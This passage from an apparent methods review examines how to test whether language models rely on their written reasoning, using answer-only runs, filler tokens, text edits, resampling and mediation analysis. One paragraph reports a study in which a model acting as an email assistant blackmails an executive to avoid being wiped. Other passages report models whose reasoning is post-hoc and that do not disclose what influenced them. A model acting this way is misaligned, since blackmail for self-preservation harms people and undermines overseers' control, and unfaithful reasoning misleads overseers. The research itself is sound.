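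Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found the same contrast in the later Llama-3.1-8B. The model couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, but it correctly answered 92% of weekday questions, 82% of month questions and 97% of hour questions when the number added was no more than one full cycle. They did not test modulo 8, but there is little reason to expect the model to do better there than with the other moduli.

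A question about weekdays has the same structure as the modular sum. If the starting day and a number of days from one to seven are independent and evenly distributed, knowing only one of them gives a one in seven chance (14%) of answering correctly. A one-bit cue raises this to 29% and a two-bit cue to 57%. A tester can therefore replace (A + B) mod 8 with "What day is three days after Friday?" and lose very little protection.

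Models vary in this ability, however. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) reports weekday scores of 86% for a Llama model, 77% for a Qwen model and 59% for a Mistral model. On twelve-hour clock sums, the Mistral model scored slightly higher than the Qwen model, at 80% against 76%. These are small models, and a current frontier model may do the modular sum easily. Checking this takes only 64 prompts, one for each pair, with both numbers visible.

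A system that fails at this stage may still have combined the two contents. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers calendar questions in two steps. It first adds the numbers in the ordinary way, so that six months after August becomes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 into February. To see the first step, they copied part of the model's internal state from a question about months into a plain addition prompt and read off the number it produced. Even for questions that the model had answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, this gave the correct total in 63% of cases. The model had often combined the two contents but failed to convert the total into a month, and a tester who saw only the wrong month would have concluded that it had not combined them.

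When the count was no longer than one cycle, most of the model's errors came on questions whose answers passed the end of the cycle, as in two months after December. Dropping those questions brings back the shortcut that the question was meant to prevent. If the tester keeps only weekday questions whose answers fall later in the same week, Saturday can lead only to Sunday, and the best guess from the starting day alone is right 29% of the time instead of 14%. If a model fails on questions that pass the end of the cycle, the tester needs to choose a different operation and balance the new set from the beginning.

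## Removing the written reasoning

Even when the question is well chosen, a model can write both contents down and read them back. The most direct way to prevent this is an answer-only condition, in which the model has to answer at once. For example, the tester asks whether Brandt or Reyk was born first and accepts only a name. If the model gets many such pairs right, it cannot have compared the years by writing them out. But it may still reason somewhere the tester isn't looking, just as the monkeys with clamped heads could apparently still cue themselves with their eyes.

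### How to run the condition

Developers train many current models to reason before they reply, so telling a model to answer directly is often not enough. The tester also has to switch off any hidden reasoning. Some companies provide a setting for this, and Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) used it for the commercial models they tested in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. If a model's weights are public, the tester can instead edit the text that the model continues from. For example, Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI, puts its reasoning between two markers. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) supplied both markers with nothing between them, so the model continued as if it had finished reasoning.

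The tester then begins the reply for the model, for example with "Answer:", so the next token should be the answer. Solved examples in the prompt also help, because a model tends to follow their format.

Finally, the tester has to check every output for written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) marked a reply wrong if it contained anything before the answer, apart from stock phrases such as "the answer is". He also limited replies from Google's Gemini models to 20 tokens. The limit alone would not have been enough, because a much shorter reply can still name the bridge entity, as in "Lennon's wife, Yoko Ono".

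Replies in the wrong format are worth counting separately from wrong answers. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B four-digit multiplications, on which it could score 90.6%. When they put a list of animals or colours between the question and the answer, its accuracy fell almost to zero. When its accuracy dropped, the model gave long replies instead of short answers, so the drops don't show that it had lost the ability to multiply.

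#### When hidden reasoning cannot be switched off

Greenblatt reported that two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, have no setting that turns reasoning off. He wrote the start of their replies for them and gave them 20 solved examples, which made them reason much less often. He marked a reply wrong if it still came with any reasoning.

This method works only if the service returns all of the model's reasoning. Greenblatt reached the models through OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many developers' models, and he could not be certain that it returned everything. He thought it a bit less than 10% likely that hidden reasoning had significantly inflated Gemini 3 Pro's scores, partly because the model stayed near chance on tasks that are very hard without written reasoning. He also found that allowing much longer replies made no substantial difference.

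Other testers can use the same check by mixing in questions that the model answers easily with written reasoning but almost never gets right without it. A good score on these in the answer-only condition would suggest that the model had reasoned where the tester could not see it. Companies change their settings, so what was true of these two models may not be true of their successors.

### The compositionality gap

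Most of the evidence about answer-only performance comes from two-hop questions, which are harder than comparing two birth years because the second lookup depends on the result of the first.

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts. They found that the models often knew both facts and still got the combined question wrong. They called this the compositionality gap:

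gap = questions with both facts right but the combination wrong / questions with both facts right.

If a model knows both facts for 80 questions and answers 48 of the combined questions correctly, the gap is 32/80, or 40%.

Two 2024 studies led by Sohee Yang examined what happens inside the model and whether its successes are genuine. The first used prompts such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". According to Brauer and colleagues, it found that models internally identify the singer, but it found weaker evidence that they then use his identity to look up his mother. Venuto and Venuto report that making the model larger strengthened evidence of the first step but did little to strengthen evidence of the second.

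The second study, *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024), removed questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text. On its measure of how well models combine facts without writing out their reasoning, the best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but only 5% when it was a year. One question with a year as the bridge entity is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A tester who used only one kind of bridge entity could therefore seriously misjudge a model's ability to combine facts this way.

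The gap has narrowed since GPT-3 but has not closed. In 2025, Khandelwal and Pavlick measured it on four tasks, one of which was to name the capital of the country that contains a given park. The gap fell from 72% in a Llama 3 model with one billion parameters to 39% in one with 405 billion, but it did not improve between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Models that could reason in writing did better but still sometimes failed. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had one of 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3. A wrong answer to a combined question therefore doesn't always mean that the model needed to write out its reasoning.

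### Facts learned apart and facts learned together

Real facts leave some doubt about shortcuts even after careful filtering. Balesni and colleagues removed that doubt by inventing couples and birthplaces. They trained models on the single facts about all 693 couples, and also on the two-hop questions about 450 of them so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. They kept the two-hop questions about the other 243 couples for the test.

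They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four learned the single facts and could usually combine them in writing, but they scored at chance in the answer-only condition. The researchers could also read the probabilities that the Llama and Qwen models gave to each answer. The correct city was barely more probable than a random city from another question, so these models weren't close to giving the right answer.

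Llama 3 8B succeeded when both facts came from the same training document. It also answered some questions correctly with no training when both facts were in the prompt, mixed in with facts about ten other couples. In that case the model doesn't have to retrieve the facts from its weights, because attention can reach both directly.

Across 17 sets of questions that paired an invented fact with a real one, Llama 3 8B recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the combined questions without written reasoning. If recalling one fact is independent of recalling the other, the model could recall both for about 64% of the questions, so it combined them in about three in ten of those. That is far from reliable, but with shortcuts excluded, it shows that a fairly small model can sometimes combine two facts internally.

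### Recent models on longer chains

Greenblatt tested larger and newer models on facts they had already learned. One of his questions was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Nikola Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Greenblatt chose steps that had little to do with one another, so that text linking the start of a question to its answer would be rare. He also made sure that always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

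Claude Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of the questions correctly when it could reason in writing, and 99.7% of the single steps. So the questions were clear, and that model, at least, knew almost all the facts. Two other models scored much lower when they could give only the answer. In the table, "filler" means Greenblatt inserted the numbers 1 to 300 after the question.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, with filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, with filler |
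|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions. Progress has been uneven, since Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5. Scores also depend on which facts the tester picks. When Greenblatt used better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

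In another version of the test, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a lookup table for each step, so that it only had to match entries in the prompt. When the problem and tables were repeated in the prompt, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. It evidently has enough layers for four simple lookups in a row. Its difficulty in chaining remembered facts must therefore come at least partly from retrieving them, which may take more layers or may produce a result that the next step cannot use.

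#### Two facts retrieved side by side

The question about Brandt and Reyk isn't a chain, so Greenblatt's sums are a closer match. For instance, he asked for the atomic number of uranium plus the age at which Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the right total on all 128 attempts.

On a larger set of such sums, Gemini 3 Pro scored 86.7% without filler, and Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when the prompt repeated the question five times. Greenblatt then asked for the element whose atomic number was the sum of two facts. Opus 4.5 fell to 7.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro, even with filler, fell to 36.0%. The models could usually combine two facts, but they often failed when they had to use the result to recall another.

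Tests of joint access should therefore use a question that requires two contents together and as little further work as possible. A sum fits, but testers can't assume that every large model can do it. Brauer and colleagues asked for sums of two numerical facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Without filler, DeepSeek V3 got only 21% right and Kimi K2 27%.

### Why the second lookup fails

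*Hopping Too Late*, a 2024 paper by Biran and colleagues, gives the best-known explanation for failures on two-hop questions, which is that the model completes the first hop too late to make the second. Suppose the model works out only at layer 20 that the performer of "Imagine" is John Lennon, but layer 10 is the one that could look up his wife. The pass has already gone beyond layer 10, so the lookup can't happen.

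That would explain why copying a late state back into an earlier layer could rescue failed questions, and why writing "Lennon" helps too.

Balesni and colleagues doubted that timing was the whole explanation. If facts were spread evenly across the layers, the first fact would come before the second in about half of all chains, so models should get about half of the questions right, but theirs did no better than chance. They also trained Llama 3 8B to store first facts only in the lower layers, up to layer 12, and second facts only in layers 12 to 24. This put every chain in the right order, but the model still failed. In a further experiment, training the model to represent the bridge entity at layer 10 did not help either.

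They suggest that the internal state that leads a model to write the bridge entity's name may not be one that its layers can use to look something up. Learning "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", while learning "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to start from "Hay" in its input. Written reasoning removes this problem because it turns the output into an input.

#### What the upper layers learn

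Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for a similar mismatch in an eight-layer transformer they trained on artificial facts. The lower layers formed the bridge entity correctly, with the transition at layer 5, but the upper layers failed to look up the second fact if the model had seen that fact only in isolation during training.

This makes sense because when the model learns a single fact, such as Hay's birth in Showing, its lower layers can already find "Showing", and the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. Learning the fact therefore never trains the upper layers to start from Hay. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear formula to the change between layer 5 and the last layer. The formula fitted almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers have to do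 more than pass on an answer.

Training the upper layers on the missing facts, supplied as internal states, repaired the failure. So did giving the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four and running the model in a loop, which let the second pass use whatever the first had learned. Both repairs fit the idea that a result computed in a late layer cannot reach the right lookup, though a small model trained on invented symbols may not be a reliable guide to a commercial one.

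#### What the model met in training

Karmim and colleagues tried to teach the missing skill through the training text. They invented 100,000 people, each with a friend and an enemy, and trained small models on their biographies. For some of these people, they added text that combined two facts. With the best mixture, the models answered 76% of new two-hop questions about those people, but only about 1% of questions about the rest. Three-hop questions stayed near 1% for everyone.

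Combined sentences that left out the bridge entity, as in "Zinedine's closest friend was born in...", raised accuracy to 54%, but accuracy stayed at 2% when the sentences named the friend. When the intermediate step is written out, a model seems to learn the separate facts but not how to join them internally.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a person must appear in combined text before a model can combine facts about that person. Venuto and Venuto's eight-layer model is a counterexample to the strongest version of this claim, at least for artificial symbols, because it learned to combine facts that it had never seen in a two-hop example.

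#### A dispute about the order of the steps

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, question whether models go through the steps in order. They took internal states from GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B, inserted them into a different prompt, and recorded which names the model then produced. This showed the earliest layer at which each name could be read.

On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the end of the question. The first bridge entity became readable only at layer 5.6, at the point where the question named its subject. If the model had worked through the chain one step at a time, the bridge entity should have become readable first. Liu and colleagues propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once and that later layers select from them.

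They saw no such reversal on two-hop questions, so their results don't contradict the timing explanation for the case it was meant to cover. The results do give testers a reason to be careful with longer chains. If the answer is available before the steps that should lead to it, the model may have reached it through a loose association between the two ends of the chain, and a correct answer would then be poor evidence that it had joined the facts in between.

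### Filler tokens as a matched control

Suppose a model answers 90% of conjunctive questions correctly with written reasoning and 40% without it. Relay through outputs may not explain the whole difference, because removing the text also removes the extra positions at which the model could compute. The tester can restore those positions with filler tokens, for example by putting 100 dots between the question and the answer. The dots are the same for every question, so they cannot carry a birth year or anything else specific to one question.

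| Condition | Extra positions? | Can a late result return to the first layer? | Does the added text carry a message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | No | No | No added text |
| Filler supplied by the tester | Yes | No | No |
| Question repeated by the tester | Yes | No | Only what the question already contained |
| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third column holds for a model without an internal loop. The first layer receives the same dot as input regardless of what the model computed in its top layer at the previous dot. Filler therefore adds room for parallel computation without adding sequential depth.

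#### From no benefit to a large one

In one of the first tests of filler, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) replaced models' written reasoning with dots and saw no gain over an immediate answer. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, reported the same for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and mathematics tests. They also showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but this took special training on tasks whose steps can run in parallel.

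More recent models benefit from filler without any such training. Greenblatt's table above shows some of the largest gains, with Gemini 3 Pro going from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. Brauer and colleagues found gains in two open models. On sums of two facts, filler raised DeepSeek V3 from 21.1% to 24.1% and Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6%. On systems of equations, where the prompt supplies all the numbers, DeepSeek V3 went from 31.1% to 61.0%. Filler placed before the question made no difference, as one would expect if the model uses those positions to work on the question.

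Brauer and colleagues' readings from inside DeepSeek V3 suggest how filler could help with chains without adding depth. With no filler, the intermediate values of a system of equations appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers but spread out over the dots. With written reasoning, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it down. Filler thus seems to make the ordinary single pass more reliable, perhaps because the model no longer has to do everything at one position. The researchers note that they compared the patterns by eye and on a single task.

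They also showed that the model uses what it computes at the dots. In 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to two different facts, they copied the cached states at 100 dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer typically rose from 96th to 11th place among the tokens the model might produce next, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer. The dots were identical in both questions, so the information must have been in the cached states. This is a kind of relay, but it stays inside the network and does not depend on anything the model has expressed.

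#### Choosing the filler

Some fillers don't work, and a poor choice can make the control misleading. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds, including lists of animals and the digits of pi, on 1,000 problems per task. Across 13 models, gains reached as much as 13 percentage points. But with Qwen3-235B, the kinds that hurt multiplication most when the prompt had no solved examples helped most when it had ten. On another arithmetic task, no filler helped this model. A tester should therefore try several kinds on a separate set of questions before choosing one for the test.

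Filler can improve a model's answers even without extra work on the question. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, filler still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication when they blocked it from attending to the question, so nothing the model computed at those positions could have been about the numbers it had to multiply. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention or where the answer stood in the text. Written reasoning might help in the same way, so a control that also has this side benefit is useful.

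The filler should match the written reasoning in length as closely as possible. Brauer and colleagues found that the gain levels off and then shrinks when the filler gets very long, so an exact match may not be feasible for a model that normally writes thousands of tokens.

It is also safer for the tester to supply the filler, because if a model decides how many dots to write, the number could carry a message, much as the moment at which L.B. stopped counting identified a digit. When asked to write its own filler, Kimi K2.5 produced the dots or numbers in 71% of attempts, and its accuracy on those attempts rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots.

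#### Repeating the question

Repeating the question is another way to add positions. It also lets the model process the opening words with access to the whole question, because every word in the second copy can attend to all of the first.

*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested the effect of repeating the prompt on several Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models. When the models were told not to reason, repetition helped in 47 of 70 tests and never hurt. When they were allowed to reason, it helped slightly or not at all. *Replay Before You Reply* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Qwen2.5-32B. The model's average score on five tests rose by 3.09 points with instructions to answer directly, but by only 0.67 with ordinary prompts.

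One likely reason for the contrast is that models often restate the question when they reason, as Leviathan and colleagues observe. Some of the benefit of written reasoning may then come from rereading the question rather than from passing along a retrieved birth year. When Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 sums of two facts with no solved examples, repeating the question five times raised its score from 64.7% to 84.7%. A tester who compared written reasoning only with a single reading of the question would have overestimated how much the model depends on its own text.

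### Why success tells a tester more than failure

If a model answers conjunctive questions correctly in a properly run answer-only condition, and the tester has excluded shortcuts, the model must have combined the two contents without passing them through text. This holds even if the model needed filler, but the tester should report the filler because the computation was spread over many positions. It also holds for a model with an internal loop, but the result is then not evidence about a single pass.

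If a model fails without written reasoning, the result is much harder to interpret than a success. When Gazzaniga asked his patients to keep their eyes still, he removed little besides the cue, so the fall in accuracy was good evidence that eye movements had been carrying the information. Forbidding a model to write removes the message, the extra token positions for computation, and the only route by which later layers' results can return to the first layer. Filler tokens restore the extra positions, but they can't separate the effect of losing the message from the effect of losing the route, because in a standard transformer the written token serves as both.

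A model may thus fail because the question needs more dependent steps than one pass allows, or because of how it learned the facts. Balesni and colleagues' models could not combine two invented facts from separate documents, yet one of them could combine an invented fact with a real one. The more natural conclusion is that this model stores only some facts in a form it can use for a second lookup, not that it was divided with respect to Russ's spouse and unified with respect to a fictional programmer's favourite language.

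Reading the model's internal states can narrow down the cause. When DeepSeek V3 gave a wrong total for two facts, Brauer and colleagues could usually still find both numbers in its states at the filler positions, but not their sum. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a failure of joint access, since both numbers were present and the model did not combine them. But the same model combined other pairs of the same kind correctly, so there was no fixed barrier between such facts. The method can also miss a sum that the model holds in some form other than a number token.

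A tester without access to the model's states can still follow up a failure by changing one thing at a time. If the model succeeds once both facts are in the prompt, the problem was in retrieving them or in the form in which it had stored them. If it succeeds with filler or a repeated question, it needed more positions or a second reading. If it can give the sum of two numbers but cannot name the element with that atomic number, it can combine the contents and fails only at the next step. If it fails in all these conditions and succeeds only when it writes out its reasoning, it depends on that writing for the question, though perhaps only for a late step in the calculation.

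A model that succeeds in the answer-only condition can compare two birth years internally, but it may still write them down and read them back when it is free to do so. To find out whether the written text affects the answer, the tester has to let the model write and then interfere with what it has written.

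## Altering the written reasoning

A model that writes down both Brandt's and Reyk's birth years before answering "Reyk" may have computed that answer before writing anything, so the written years don't prove that it relayed information through its outputs. If it had already computed the answer, changing the text would not change the answer.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

Researchers look for early answers with a probe, a simple formula that predicts something about a model's output from its internal states. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes one for yes-or-no questions. It averages the model's state at the last token before the reasoning begins, separately for questions the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and uses the difference between the averages to predict answers to new questions.

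Probes can sometimes predict a model's answer very early. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes identified DeepSeek-R1's final answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, significantly more often than chance while the model was still reading the question. On GPQA-Diamond, which has harder science questions, the answers became readable much more gradually. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues could sometimes read a reasoning model's decision to call a software tool before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal state towards the other decision, its behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The written reasoning then often justified the new decision instead of resisting it.

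A model's answer can be predictable before it is settled. According to *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), even a strong early reading is not evidence of when the model settled on its answer, and a probe placed just before the text names a possible answer may be detecting the upcoming word. A model might favour "Reyk" from the start and still change its answer if the text gave his birth year as 1878, and a probe can't show whether it would.

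### Cutting the text short

The simplest intervention is to stop the reasoning early and ask for the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues proposed this test in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and tried it on a model with 175 billion parameters. They collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question in eight multiple-choice tests, cut each sample off after each sentence in turn, and checked whether the model gave the same answer as with the full text.

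The written reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three tests of school-level science, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems. A smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger one did on seven of the eight tests. Lanham and colleagues suspected that a model relies less on its text when it can already answer without it. A tester therefore has to check how much a given model relies on its text for a given kind of question.

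Measuring how much reasoning improves accuracy is a poor substitute for this check. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from China's civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Yet when Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, LogiQA's answers changed more than those on any other task except AQuA. Written reasoning can evidently change many answers while barely improving overall accuracy.

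For the question about Brandt and Reyk, the most useful place to cut the written reasoning is between the first year and the second. If the model still answers such questions correctly, it must have obtained Reyk's year internally, because the text doesn't contain it. If its accuracy falls to chance, the missing sentence contributed something, but the tester can't tell what, as with a failure in an answer-only condition.

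### Inserting an error

Inserting an error changes the content of the written reasoning but keeps its length roughly the same. Lanham and colleagues had another model write a mistaken version of one sentence, then let the original model continue from there and give an answer. One problem stated that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owned at least four. After an edit changed the 24% to 20%, the model worked out 6% instead of 7.2%, so it had clearly used the altered number. Since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%. Across the eight tests, errors changed answers most on AQuA and LogiQA, the two tests where cutting the text also had the largest effect.

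In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a similar test on three newer but fairly small models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue. The table shows how often the model then followed the error to a wrong answer.

| Model | Grade-school maths | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks |
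|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, trained for reasoning | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma followed the error more often on tasks that were harder for it, and the kind of error mattered much less. When Jia and Mu altered numbers in multi-step arithmetic, which was difficult for Gemma, it followed 64.5% of the errors, compared with 3.9% for the same kind of error in grade-school maths. Whether the altered number was slightly or very wrong changed these rates by at most four percentage points. The figures for BIG-Bench Hard are probably too high, because two human annotators reviewed a small sample of cases counted as following the error and judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of them.

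Reasoning models seem much more robust in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026), which tested seven kinds of edit to the reasoning of nine models, including false mathematical facts, unrelated Wikipedia text and faulty steps. The models nearly always recovered and gave the right answer. Two stayed above 99% accuracy even after as many as five faulty steps, with room to reason between the steps. But von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all nine models could already solve, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that models rely least on the written reasoning for such problems.

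If the answer follows an inserted error, the text influenced it. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because in these experiments the model went on writing after the edit. It could restate the right number later and then read it, which would still be relay through outputs. The grade-school maths problems given to Gemma also contained the right numbers. The 96% of cases in which Gemma did not follow the error therefore don't show that it had done the calculation internally before it wrote.

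### Swapping one content

A swap test replaces one content with another whose consequence the tester can work out in advance. Suppose a model that has learned the two locker numbers, 5 for Brandt and 6 for Reyk, writes them down before it gives their sum modulo 8, which is 3. The tester changes the 6 to a 2 and requires an immediate one-token answer, so the model can't write the 6 again. There are three possible outcomes:

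- If the model answers 7, it has used the 2 from the text.
- If it answers 3, it has used the 6 from somewhere else, probably its own memory of the fact.
- If it gives any other number, the edit may have disrupted it, or it may be unable to do the sum.

The question about who was born first would give a less clear result, because if the edit merely confused the model, its answer would still seem to follow the replacement half the time, instead of one time in eight. The tester must also remove anything the model worked out from the original number, such as a total of 11.

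The tester should swap each content separately, because a model might read Reyk's number from the text and remember Brandt's. A harmless edit, such as changing "Reyk's locker number is 6" to "the number of Reyk's locker is 6", shows how much editing alone disturbs the model. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) uses both kinds of edit. It changes one intermediate value in a problem, has a program recalculate the correct answer, and counts how often the model gives that answer. For comparison, it also makes an edit that preserves the meaning, so the answer should stay the same. In that paper, counting unreadable replies as failures to follow the change gives a larger effect than leaving them out, so a tester should report both results.

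A tester can't replace this experiment by asking the model what it relied on. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) keeps the prompt unchanged and inserts a fragment into the model's reasoning, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. As the title indicates, these fragments affected the outputs, but the models did not report their influence.

If the model answers 7, it reads the text and lets it override any internal copy. This does not show that the model relied on the text before the edit, because in the original run the text and the memory both gave 6, and either could have produced the 3. The swap test shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, so the tester also needs to know whether the model can answer without writing.

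### Resampling a sentence

The tester can also have the model write a sentence again from the point just before it, rather than supplying a replacement. The new sentence is often different. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, using one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it. They then compared the final answers, counting regenerated continuations only if the new sentence differed enough in meaning from the original.

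Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt affected the answer more than sentences in which it recalled a fact or did a calculation. In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed in its thirteenth sentence to convert the number to decimal first, which led it to 19. Cutting the text off at that point and demanding an answer did not reveal the sentence's importance, because the model had not yet done the calculation.

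A sentence that states a fact can get a low score even if the model needs the fact, because a model that leaves Reyk's locker number out of one sentence may write it in the next. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by resampling whenever the deleted idea reappears, until they have continuations that never mention it. They applied the method to a scenario in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Sentences about the model's own survival were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often it resorted to blackmail. Removing sentences in which it planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

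To test for relay, the tester would resample until the text never states Reyk's number, then check whether the model still gives the right sum. If it does, the model didn't need to write the number. If the sum is wrong, writing the number was probably necessary, although the new text may also have led the model to a different method.

Resampling can also produce a natural swap. Suppose a model is unsure of Reyk's number and writes 6 in some runs and 2 in others. If the text is identical up to that number, so are the internal states, and only the random choice of token differs. If the answers then differ as expected from the numbers, the written number must have caused the difference. This works only for facts the model is unsure about, and the model may rely more on its text for those than for facts it knows well.

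The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so 100 continuations per sentence comes to about 14,400 for an average solution. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how much each part of a text contributes with less computation, since the number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the number of parts. On five datasets and four reasoning models, its estimates matched the models' behaviour better than those of other methods. A tester could use it to decide which sentences of a long text are worth swapping.

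### Blocking attention to chosen words

With access to a model's internals, a tester can leave the text intact and prevent later tokens from attending to part of it. Bogdan and colleagues blocked attention to one sentence at a time, in every layer, and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking is meant to isolate a sentence's direct influence, whereas resampling also includes its influence through the sentences in between. Blocking also puts the model in a situation that never occurred in training.

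To use this in a test of relay, the tester would block attention from every later token to Reyk's written number, then look at the answer. Blocking attention only from the token that produces the answer isn't enough, because a token in between may have attended to the number and passed the information on.

If the answer changes, it depended on something at that position. Blocking an equally long but irrelevant phrase shows whether the disruption alone could explain the change. If the answer stays the same, the number was available elsewhere. One likely place is the token just before the number, because its internal state led the model to write 6. Later tokens can still attend to that state, so the model could use the number without attending to the written token.

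A changed answer leaves some doubt about the route, because the model may have needed the cached states at that position rather than the written number. Experiments that overwrite the internal states at reasoning tokens have the same problem. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) compares the damage from overwriting these states with the damage from similar changes elsewhere. In some cases it finds almost no extra damage, even though the written reasoning looks plausible. Neither the words nor the states behind them mattered much to the answer in those cases. When there is extra damage, the tester needs a swap test to find out whether the word itself carried the content.

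### Separating the text from other routes

A swap can also measure how much of a content's influence passes through the words. Statisticians call this causal mediation analysis. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied it to written reasoning by treating the text as a step between the problem and the answer.

Let b be the original second content and b′ the replacement. T(b) is the text that the model writes when the second content is b. Y(b, T(b)) is 1 if the answer fits b′ when the content is b and the text is T(b), and 0 otherwise. E means the average over many questions and runs. Then

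direct effect = E[Y(b′, T(b))] − E[Y(b, T(b))]

effect through the text = E[Y(b, T(b′))] − E[Y(b, T(b))].

The direct effect and the effect through the text are both increases in how often the answer fits the new content. For the direct effect, the tester changes the content but keeps the old text. For the effect through the text, the tester keeps the old content but supplies the text that the new content would have produced.

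For the locker numbers, the tester can train two copies of a model that differ in one fact. One learns that Reyk's number is 6 and the other that it is 2, while both learn that Brandt's is 5. The tester then gives each copy's written reasoning to the other and records how often the answer is 7, the sum that fits the 2. These figures are invented:

| | Text written by the copy that learned 6 | Text written by the copy that learned 2 |
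|---|---|---|
| Copy that learned 6 answers | 2% | 62% |
| Copy that learned 2 answers | 12% | 97% |

The direct effect is 12 − 2 = 10 percentage points. The effect through the text is 62 − 2 = 60 points. The total effect of changing both the fact and the text is 97 − 2 = 95 points, which is 25 more than the other two effects combined.

The extra 25 points arise because each source has more influence when the other agrees with it. In an extreme case, a model might answer 7 only if its memory and the text both gave 2. Changing either one alone would then have no effect, but changing both would have an effect of 100 points. Another model might answer 7 whenever either source gave 2, so changing one or both would have an effect of 100 points. The effect of changing the text also depends on which copy the tester starts from. It is 97 − 12 = 85 points for the copy that learned 2, and 60 points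 for the other copy. Dividing 60 by 95 therefore doesn't show that 63% of the effect went through the text. The simplest solution is to report all four percentages.

When a copy receives the other's text, it receives none of the other's cached states, so it has to process the text from the beginning with its own weights. The effect through the text therefore measures relay through outputs. Anything a copy computes internally while processing the text, but does not express, counts towards the direct effect.

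#### Contents the text never mentions

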